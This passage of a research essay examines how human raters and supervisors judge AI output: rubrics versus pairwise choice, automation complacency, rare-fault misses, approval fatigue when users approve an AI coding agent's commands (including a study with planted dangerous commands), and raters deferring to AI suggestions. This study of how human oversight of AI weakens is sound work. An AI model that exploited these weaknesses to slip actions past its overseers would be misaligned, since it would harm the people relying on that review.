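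The difference between the two sets of labels carried over to the models trained on them. Models trained on the first set wrongly reported violations more often than those trained on the second, and their accuracy fell about as much as it would from adding 20% to 40% random noise to the labels.

Which set of labels is better depends on its use. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that a system meant to reproduce human judgements of violations needs labels from people who were judging violations. A landlord who wants every large dog out might prefer the stricter set. For preference labels, the practical danger is collecting one kind and treating it as the other. For example, if raters report whether a reply contains medical advice and software converts every "yes" into "unsafe", the labels will probably be harsher than if the same raters had decided whether the reply broke a rule about unsafe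 medical advice.

### A test with 51 lawyers

*JudgmentBench* provides the most direct comparison of rubrics with overall judgement. In the study, 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience assessed AI-written legal work. The 30 tasks included writing questions for a first client interview and revising an indemnity clause in the client's favour. The tasks and rubrics came from Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, which had between 2 and 26 criteria, and other legal experts reviewed them.

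The researchers needed outputs whose order of quality they knew in advance, without using rubric scores or pairwise comparisons to define it. So they told an AI model to write each output at one of three levels, "excellent", "good" or "intermediate", applied to analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance together. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, picking a winner each time with no ties allowed. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise choices.

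| | Pairwise choice | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| How often the better output came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per assessment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For the first row, the researchers pooled all the lawyers' judgements on a task. The correlation is 1 if the pooled results put the three levels in the intended order and −1 if they reverse it. The second row covers individual judgements, with tied rubric scores counted as half.

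Pairwise choice did better in both rows, but the gap looks much bigger in the first because pooling magnifies small differences in accuracy. Each pair of levels on each task got about 17 choices. If 17 people make independent mistakes and are each right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If they are each right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The actual results were close to this. Pooled choices put 91% of pairs of levels in the right order, and pooled rubric scores put 57% in the right order. The 0.908 is therefore the accuracy of a panel of lawyers, whereas a single lawyer choosing between two outputs was wrong about a third of the time.

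Length also complicates the result. In 99.3% of the original pairs, the better output was the longer one. To separate the two, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again, after replacing the worse output with a new one that was longer than the excellent one. The share of choices for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Suppose that length adds L percentage points when the excellent output is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, and that everything else adds Q. Then

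$$50 + Q + L = 70.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50 + Q - L = 43.7$$

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. This is where the estimate comes from that about 66% of the advantage above chance was associated with length. It also implies that, with outputs of equal length, the lawyers would have chosen the excellent one about 57% of the time. That isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%, though the two figures come from different sets of comparisons and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

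The lawyers can't have been simply picking the longer output, because that would have made them right 99.3% of the time in the original pairs. The new outputs may have been better than the ones they replaced, since extra words can contain extra analysis. With only 12 lawyers, the estimate is very rough, and the share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 6% to 57%.

The rubrics often failed to separate better outputs from worse ones. When the researchers compared outputs from two different quality levels on a single criterion, both got the same points about three-quarters of the time. When the points differed, the better output scored higher only slightly more often than the worse one. Excellent outputs got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%.

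The criteria may have measured the wrong things, and a different rubric might have done better. In five rubrics the researchers examined, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities they had varied, but most of the matching items were about completeness. An excellent memo and an intermediate one might both get the same point for mentioning a filing deadline, even if only the excellent one explained what to do if the client had already missed it.

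Lawyers with a rubric also scored one output at a time, while the others compared two side by side, which is usually easier. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the rubric group's worse results came from the criteria, from adding up the points, or from the lack of a direct comparison.

The constructed levels may also not quite match what lawyers mean by quality. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years of experience, the most senior in the study, chose the intended output only 55.7% of the time, though seven is a small group.

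### How analysing reasons can make choices worse

Scoring criteria may change a rater's opinion as well as record it. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed with the experts less than students who just gave their preferences. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither.

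Wilson and Schooler offer a different explanation for each task. Analysing reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to choose. For example, someone explaining why they like a jam may talk about how easily it spreads, because that is easier to describe than the taste, and then choose a spreadable jam. Rating many attributes can make the options seem more alike, since most things are good in some ways and bad in others. The second explanation would fit the many tied criteria in *JudgmentBench*, but nobody has shown that the lawyers' ties had the same cause.

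These results probably apply to some rating tasks and not others. A rater choosing between two poems is much like a student tasting jam, but a rater checking a contract has to analyse it, because a missing clause doesn't produce an immediate feeling that something is wrong. Agreement with experts is also a debatable measure of success, because if the experts rated the jams without analysing their reasons, they would naturally agree more with students who did the same.

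The students also made the final choice themselves, without using a formula. So the studies are a reason to be careful about making raters consider many criteria, but they don't show that adding up the scores would have been a mistake.

### The case for a formula

Research on the combining step, which goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, mostly favours using a formula. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe two ways to make a prediction from facts about a person. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, sometimes with colleagues, while the mechanical method applies an equation or a similar fixed rule. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the clinical one.

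Later reviews found the same pattern. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues) reviewed studies of health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues) found a larger difference in hiring and university admissions. Predictions of job performance improved by more than 50% when a formula combined the information, according to the abstract quoted by Decision Science News. The formula outperformed even experts who knew the jobs and organisations well.

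The formula's inputs can still include human judgements, such as an interviewer's ratings. Reviews of this research suggest that people are good at gathering information but worse at combining it. One likely reason is that they weigh the same information inconsistently. A tired interviewer may give a weak reference more weight at five o'clock than at nine, while a formula always treats the same ratings the same way.

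A company could apply this to preference labels by having raters score accuracy, clarity and tone, then using a formula to combine the scores into a verdict. This might help less than the reviews suggest, partly because employers can check a hiring formula against how well people did the job, while many preference labels have no such outcome to check against. The weights in a rubric may therefore just be somebody's opinion. That may not matter much, because the reviews also found that the choice of formula matters less than having one.

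The second, more serious reason is that these reviews studied how to combine information, while a rubric also determines what information is available. If two memos get the same points on three-quarters of the criteria, no formula can recover the differences that the rater noticed but had nowhere to record. The emergency-room formula for bleeding patients had a similar weakness.

Laying the studies side by side shows how little they overlap.

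| Study | Part that changed | Measure of success | Result of the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röttger and colleagues | Neither, only the standard | Agreement between raters | Better |
| *Safe RLHF* | Collecting | Agreement between raters | Better |
| Glaese and colleagues | Both | Agreement between raters | Better |
| Balagopalan and colleagues | Both | Match with direct verdicts | Too many violations |
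| *JudgmentBench* | Both | Intended order of quality | Worse |
| Wilson and Schooler | Collecting | Expert opinion | Worse |
| Grove and colleagues, Kuncel and colleagues | Combining | Accuracy of predictions | Better |

The first three studies, which make rules look good, measured reliability, meaning agreement between raters. In studies that compared people's judgements with an outside standard of quality, those who had to work through criteria did worse. The evidence for combining scores by formula is much stronger, because it comes from many studies that checked predictions against real outcomes. So a company has better grounds for using a formula to combine scores than for assuming that its list of criteria is good.

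### What itemised scores are good for

Rubrics also record the reasons for a preference, an advantage that none of those measures includes. A pairwise choice shows only that the rater preferred memo B, while a rubric score also shows that memo A lost two points for omitting a deadline, which someone can check against the memo. If the developer later decides that tone matters less, it can recalculate the totals without paying anyone to read the memos again. The separate scores aren't perfectly reliable, because a rater's overall opinion of a memo can influence them, which psychologists call the halo effect.

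A criterion can also make raters do a check they would otherwise skip. For example, Anthropic's raters presumably would not have preferred replies with dead links if they had been instructed to open every link.

It is less clear that experts take shortcuts of this kind. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 preferences from a project in which 102 researchers compared AI-written answers to scientific questions, all with citations. After allowing for length and content, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. An answer with a similar lead in the variety of its sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

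This pattern could have come from experts who glanced at the references and liked the variety, or from experts who read the sources and found that half of them were padding. The experts had access to the sources, but the data don't show how many they opened. The best hint of a shortcut comes from a smaller set of 169 comparisons, in which people penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists. Raters can spot that mismatch without reading any sources, though it is also a real fault. The results do count against a rubric that gives a point for every citation, which would have pushed these experts' labels slightly away from their actual preferences.

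Developers have also begun to use rubrics directly as rewards. Typically an AI model scores each reply against the criteria, and the total replaces the reward model's score. People may write the rubric, but they don't judge the individual replies. *JudgmentBench* cites two encouraging results from earlier work. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) reported that training on checklists produced better instruction following than training with preference-based reward models. Gunjal and colleagues (2026) reported that in medicine and science, rubrics did better than a judge's single overall rating, whether or not the judge had a reference answer.

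Rubrics should work well for judging instruction following, because a request is often already a list of requirements. If a user wants 200 words in French with no mention of the weather, a judge can check each point separately. Medicine and science also have many questions with agreed answers, and a developer can generate criteria from those answers. Lawyers often disagree about the right answer, so good results in medicine may not carry over to law.

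In *JudgmentBench*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored the same legal work with the same rubrics, and the better output received the higher score only 42.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. The itemised scores show that excellent outputs earned more points than intermediate ones (10.3 on average against 9.4) but also lost more in penalties (3.0 against 1.9), so their totals were slightly lower. A developer who used these totals as rewards would have been training a model to produce intermediate legal work rather than excellent work.

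When the researchers dropped the penalties, the share of tasks in which excellent work scored above intermediate work rose from 37% to 83%. For the human lawyers, the share rose only from 57% to 63%. The penalties were recorded separately, so the researchers didn't have to grade anything again.

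## Complacency in people who review automated output

People who review work that is nearly always fine can stop judging it, even when no rule dictates their verdict. Research on automation complacency in pilots and other supervisors is therefore also relevant to people who approve an AI agent's commands or review its code.

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes how designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who also has to watch the machine. That person gets little practice at the job but must take over when the machine fails, so automation can increase the need for training. Watching for rare failures is also exhausting.

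### The flight simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a moving target on course and managed the fuel by hand, while a program watched for system malfunctions and dealt with the ones it detected. The person had to catch the rest. For some people, the program's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant program were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the program missed.

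*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a smaller experiment with the same simulator. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. The program detected 14 of them at its high reliability level and nine at its low level, leaving two or seven for the person to catch. People whose program alternated between the levels were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose program stayed at one level went on missing many of them. The researchers turned the program off for the last 20 minutes. The people who had used a constant program improved, but they still caught fewer malfunctions than the others.

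When a program's reliability stayed constant, people checked it about as poorly whether it missed 44% of malfunctions or 12.5%. The difference was not significant. This suggests that people check less when a system is predictable, even if it is often wrong. But with only 24 people spread over four subgroups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The researchers had also told everyone to focus on the two manual tasks and warned them that the program was not completely reliable. Some of the neglect was therefore people doing as they were told. But the instructions can't explain why the groups differed, since every group got the same ones.

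In the 1993 paper's second experiment, watching for malfunctions was the only task, and people caught the failures very efficiently regardless of how the program behaved. So they were able to see the failures, but in the first experiment their attention was on other tasks.

In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey trace complacency to divided attention and report it in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate it. In one study they cover, pilots with about 440 hours of flying experience noticed more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups showed complacency. Training does not reliably prevent automation bias either, so a company shouldn't assume experienced reviewers are immune.

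### Rare faults

A reliable system also leaves its supervisor with few faults to find, and people are bad at finding rare things. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed the tool more often when it seldom appeared, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that later experiments have raised miss rates from about 10% to 30% or 40% just by making the target rarer.

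People miss very rare targets even more often. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of these, compared with 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained professional screeners miss rare targets too.

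*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and a display showing people which areas they hadn't looked at yet. Becker and colleagues had more success when they mixed in extra targets and told people afterwards where each one was, though this mostly helped people find real targets that looked like the extra ones.

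### Two ways to miss more

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons why a supervisor who approves an AI agent's commands might start missing more of the harmful ones. The supervisor may have become worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones, or may now need stronger evidence before objecting.

Let H be the hit rate, the share of harmful commands that the supervisor objects to. Let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that the supervisor objects to. The usual measure of discrimination is

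$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.1) is −1.28. If someone objects to 80% of harmful commands and 10% of harmless ones, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Someone who objects equally often to both kinds has a d′ of 0.

The threshold for objecting, which researchers call the criterion, is

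$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher c means the person is more reluctant to object. The table shows three ways the supervisor's hit rate can fall from 80% to 50%.

| What changed | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Higher threshold | 50% | 1.7% | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| Poorer discrimination | 50% | 33% | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Approves 37.5% of commands unread | 50% | 6.25% | 1.53 | 0.77 |

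A manager who knew only the hit rate couldn't tell these cases apart. With a higher threshold, the supervisor distinguishes harmful from harmless commands as well as before but doesn't object to doubtful ones. With poorer discrimination, an objection is much weaker evidence of harm, because the supervisor now objects to a third of the harmless commands as well. The supervisor in the last row reads some commands as carefully as before and approves the rest without reading them, so the results look like a mixture of the other two cases.

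In visual search, rare targets mainly change people's threshold for reporting a target. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rare targets raised this threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations on average. The change in d′ was about 0.13 standard deviations and not significant. Smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, so 1.8 is probably too high. Expertise made no reliable difference.

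Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer a different explanation. They had 60 people look for a T among L shapes over 1,420 trials. The T appeared in 10% of trials for some people and in 50% for others. They asked after a quarter of the trials whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

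If mind wandering simply meant answering without looking, as in the last row of the table, d′ should fall, but the combined studies don't show that. However, mind wandering needn't be all or nothing. Dewis and colleagues also gave people no feedback, whereas people in many of the older studies received it. The two explanations may each be right about different tasks.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

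An AI agent completes a task in many small steps, and a supervisor may have to approve each one. Anthropic designed its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and warned of "approval fatigue". The figure had reached 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

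A high approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped checking. If 3% of commands deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Someone who refused 3% of commands at random would have the same approval rate but catch only 3% of the bad ones. The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret, because Claude may have started proposing better commands.

Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Users are therefore willing to say no, which makes the 97% look more like habit. But a user may reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, whereas few people have strong feelings about a command that lists the files in a folder.

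To measure how often reviewers catch bad commands, someone has to know which commands are bad, and the easiest way is to plant them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the study replaced the real command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

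These figures warrant caution. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been hastier to begin with. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with its own automatic check. Still, 13.6% is so low that manual approval would not look like much of a safeguard unless real users were far more careful than the testers.

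The drop from 17% to 5% could reflect lower sensitivity (d′) or a higher threshold for refusing. If testers refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, which is about how often ordinary users refuse requests, d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.24. If their refusals of harmless commands fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ stayed at 0.93 and only the threshold rose. To know which happened, we would need their false-alarm rates early and late in a session.

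Checking less can also be a sensible decision. If an agent makes one harmful mistake in 1,000 commands and each check takes a minute, a supervisor spends nearly 17 hours on checks for each mistake. The checks are worth the time if the mistake would delete a company's customer records, but not if it would delete a scratch file. However, a supervisor who approves commands without reading them can't tell how much harm the next mistake would do.

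### Where review with AI has worked

The best evidence against a gloomy view of reviewer complacency comes from breast screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Normally two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

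Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, even though the conditions seem ideal for complacency, since cancer is rare and the radiologists could rely on a machine. Both groups had a specificity of 98.5%, meaning that 1.5% of women without cancer got a false alarm. If we treat each kind of screening as a single reviewer, d′ was about 3.03 with AI and 2.81 without. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

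So help from AI can improve the verdicts of a group of experts, even when they are looking for something rare. The trial doesn't show that the radiologists avoided complacency. The software may have found enough extra cancers to outweigh any that radiologists overlooked because it hadn't marked them. To find out, researchers could compare how often radiologists found the cancers that the software missed, with and without its help.

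This hardly matters to a hospital, which wants to find cancers and doesn't care who finds them, but it matters a great deal to a company that pays raters for information that software doesn't already provide.

Code review at software companies is a similar arrangement, in which colleagues check a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that set out to double its output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, AI was contributing to about 90% of pull requests, and output per developer had roughly doubled.

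The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of later fixes. The silent approvals look like complacency, but if reviewers had been letting through many more serious faults, at least some would probably have led to more reversals or fixes.

Human reviewers may not be the reason the rate of reversals stayed flat, though. Within months of the company setting its target, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, so software may have caught problems that people had stopped looking for. AI may also have written code that needed less checking. And that rate covers only problems that somebody noticed by April 2026, so it leaves out badly organised code that will be hard to change in two years. The study also covers only one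 company, which was unusually keen on AI. He and colleagues show that thinner human review didn't cause an obvious increase in failures there, but they don't show what the remaining human approvals contributed.

### How preference rating differs

A cancer that radiologists miss will usually cause symptoms eventually, and faulty code may crash. But if a rater gives a six to a reply with a false date in it, the label goes into the training data with thousands of others, and probably nobody ever notices the mistake. The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because they followed women for two years. Most developers can't do a similar follow-up for labels, so good results from radiology and code review are weak evidence that raters are still checking.

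Raters also rarely find out about their own mistakes, which could make their threshold for reporting an error rise less when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that rare targets raised people's thresholds for reporting a target more when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. That feedback repeatedly confirms that "nothing there" was the correct answer, which probably encourages people to give it again. Without feedback, the shift was smaller. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories, it reversed, and people widened a category as examples of it became rarer.

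Raters might therefore become fussier as chatbots improve. A slightly patronising sentence that seemed harmless among many bad replies might lower a good reply's score by a point once bad replies are rare. The experiments behind this idea used tasks such as classifying skin lesions, where the effect was weak, so it is only a guess that it also happens with chatbot replies. If it does, it would be a problem for a developer who compares this year's scores with last year's, because the same rater could give the same reply a lower score.

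The form of the question also matters. A threshold for objecting affects scores and safety flags, but it has much less effect when a rater must choose between two replies. Suppose one reply has a harmful fault and the other doesn't, and the rater picks whichever seems less faulty. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, the chance of picking the better reply depends only on d′:

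$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. The supervisor in the table would be right 93% of the time at the start, and still 93% of the time with a higher threshold. Poorer discrimination would reduce that to 62%. If the supervisor left 37.5% of the pairs unread and guessed, the figure would be 77%.

Pairwise choices offer some protection against the threshold shift that dominates the visual search studies, but not against raters who have stopped reading or checking facts. A rater who assumes that a chatbot's dates are right, because they usually are, can't use a wrong date to choose between two replies.

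It isn't clear how common this kind of neglect is among raters. In the flight simulator, complacency disappeared when people had only one task, and raters comparing two replies have no separate task like managing fuel. But judging a reply involves several jobs at once, including working out what the user wanted, following the guidelines and checking facts. Checking facts is probably the easiest of these to drop under a time limit, because a reply looks the same whether or not the rater has checked its dates. Raters who also see an AI's suggested verdict have another reason not to check.

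## Raters who see or use AI suggestions

Raters who see an AI's suggested label often adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how often in an experiment with 410 raters and more than 7,000 annotations. The raters read quotes from recorded community discussions and marked which themes each one contained, rather than comparing chatbot replies.

The main part of the experiment used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Raters could apply any of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", and five people labelled each quote. A control group worked without help, while three other groups saw labels suggested by OpenAI's GPT-4. One of these groups saw a list headed "Suggested tags", another saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and the third saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form.

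The table shows what share of GPT-4's suggested labels the raters also chose.

| Raters who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% comes from the group with highlighted labels. Telling raters that the suggestions came from AI did not notably change how helpful they found them.

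The earlier example assumed that five raters copy a shared suggestion half the time. That figure was invented, but these results suggest a similar one. If all the suggestions were equally easy to agree with, each rater's chance of choosing a suggested label must have risen from about 45% to about 70%. Raters who copied slightly less than half the time, and otherwise judged as before, would produce that rise. Some suggestions were surely easier to agree with than others, and roughly adjusting for this puts the rate slightly above half. Some of this may not be copying, though, because a suggestion can remind a rater of a label they would have chosen themselves had they not overlooked it among the 20.

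The suggestions didn't save time. Raters spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, although the assisted groups also had to answer a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted raters felt more confident and thought they understood the task better.

They also failed comprehension checks no more often than the control group. The failure rate across all groups was 11.6%. However, each person got only two checks, and the researchers had chosen quotes on which nearly everyone agreed in a trial run. Such checks can catch a rater who isn't reading, but are much less likely to catch one who reads every quote and defers to GPT-4 on the difficult ones.

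### Marking a model against its own suggestions

Developers often use human labels as the answer key when they test a model. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key, with recall (R), the share of the answer key's labels that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-4's average F1 score (out of 1) was 0.47 against labels from unassisted raters and 0.79 against labels from raters who had seen its suggestions as a list.

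GPT-4's labels were the same in both tests, and only the answer key changed. If raters had accepted every suggestion and added nothing, GPT-4 would have scored a perfect 1, even if its suggestions had been random. The evaluation is circular because a high score can mean either that the model is good or that raters accepted its suggestions uncritically.

Taking the suggestions from a different model may not solve the problem. Schroeder and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. It scored 0.44 against the labels of unassisted raters and 0.79 against those of raters who saw its suggestions. Against labels made by GPT-4 alone, it scored 0.62. The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unassisted raters, so an answer key made with one model's help would probably raise the other's score too.

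The suggestions also changed how the community appeared in the labels. Unassisted raters found only four quotes in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, while raters with GPT-4's list found 19. A health department deciding whether to publish more statistics might draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of labels.

The experiment can't show which set of labels was better, because nobody had established the right labels independently. GPT-4 may have applied the label too loosely and led the raters to do the same. But the unassisted raters are an unreliable standard, since their agreement in the trial run was only low to moderate, and they may have missed 15 real examples. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers at tasks such as identifying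 the topic of a tweet. If GPT-4 was also more accurate than the raters on the vaccine quotes, moving towards its labels would have been an improvement.

Suggestions might affect preference labels differently, so the copying rate for vaccine themes may not apply to chatbot replies. A rater comparing two replies has no long list of options to remember, so a suggested winner can't help by reminding them of one they forgot. But when the replies are close in quality, the rater has little reason to resist the suggestion.

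### Suggestions on questions with known answers

To test whether assistance makes verdicts better or worse, researchers need tasks with right answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 1,918 Gemini-written sentences that careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. An AI system that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Ordinary raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence was right 80.6% of the time.

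The raters were still useful where the AI was unsure. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that gave the same verdict as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the 62% cutoff after seeing which cutoffs worked best on these same sentences.

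They then tried nine ways of helping raters with the difficult sentences, and the results depended heavily on what the raters saw. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. But they did significantly worse than unassisted raters when the verdict was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so this kind of help did not reliably improve accuracy.

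Raters did better when they saw only the search results and quotations from relevant web pages. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences the AI had judged wrongly, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Raters can judge a quotation for themselves, so it can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

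With this evidence, combining human and AI verdicts reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% before. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1%. By then the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing raters the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help. A company that tests an assistant on new raters should therefore test it again after they have practiced.

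Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a much smaller gain from combining people and AI. Their questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% correctly, compared with 49.9% for a majority vote of human raters, and the best combination reached only 69.3%. The raters were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify which ones. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

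Raters saw the AI's two most likely answers, with short explanations, for 122 questions on which it was unsure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. About two-thirds of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on the ones the AI had got wrong. Raters also tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

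The ten-point rise in accuracy is useful if the only goal is more right answers. It is a much weaker reason to pay raters, because those who saw the AI's answers did barely better than the AI itself. However, these raters were members of the public, and some of the questions were on doctoral-level science. Experts might have rejected more of the bad suggestions.

More explanation doesn't necessarily help people tell good AI recommendations from bad ones. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people made decisions with the help of an AI model's recommendation, and some also read an analysis written by a language model. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed bad recommendations.

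### Critiques that point out faults

The best argument for giving raters AI assistance is that an AI can find faults they would miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they trained to criticise code. Each critique quotes part of an answer and explains what is wrong with it. In one example, CriticGPT pointed out that a program meant to keep users inside one folder checked only the beginning of the file path, a check that an attacker could get around.

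Contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT, so the bugs' locations were known. They also had to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which should have made the test harder for the AI. CriticGPT still caught far more bugs than human reviewers. Those reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data, had a median of five years' experience with Python, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review.

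CriticGPT also invented bugs. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but reported more false ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, their critiques were more thorough than those by people alone and had fewer invented bugs than those by CriticGPT alone. Contractors often deleted some of CriticGPT's comments.

In the test most relevant to preference labels, the researchers ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a possible problem, another contractor reviewed the answer and the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a fault that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor rated a "flawless" answer that poorly only 6% of the time.

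The critiques probably helped less than the gap between 24% and 6% suggests. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem, and those may have been worse than average. A persuasive but false critique could also have lowered some ratings. Still, contractors did not mark the answer down substantially in the other 76% of cases, so they can't have believed every complaint.

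Newer models should be better critics than CriticGPT, but a problem that McAleese and colleagues raised remains. Critiques may remove some human biases and introduce new ones that are consistent across raters. A plausible complaint about a bug that doesn't exist could mislead a whole panel, much as a wrong suggested answer can. The researchers did not train a model on labels made with critiques, so they could only assume that catching more bugs would produce a better model.

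Unlike a suggested score alone, a critique can give raters a specific claim to check. For example, if a critique says that a program crashes on an empty file, the rater can run the program on one.

### Raters who use AI in secret

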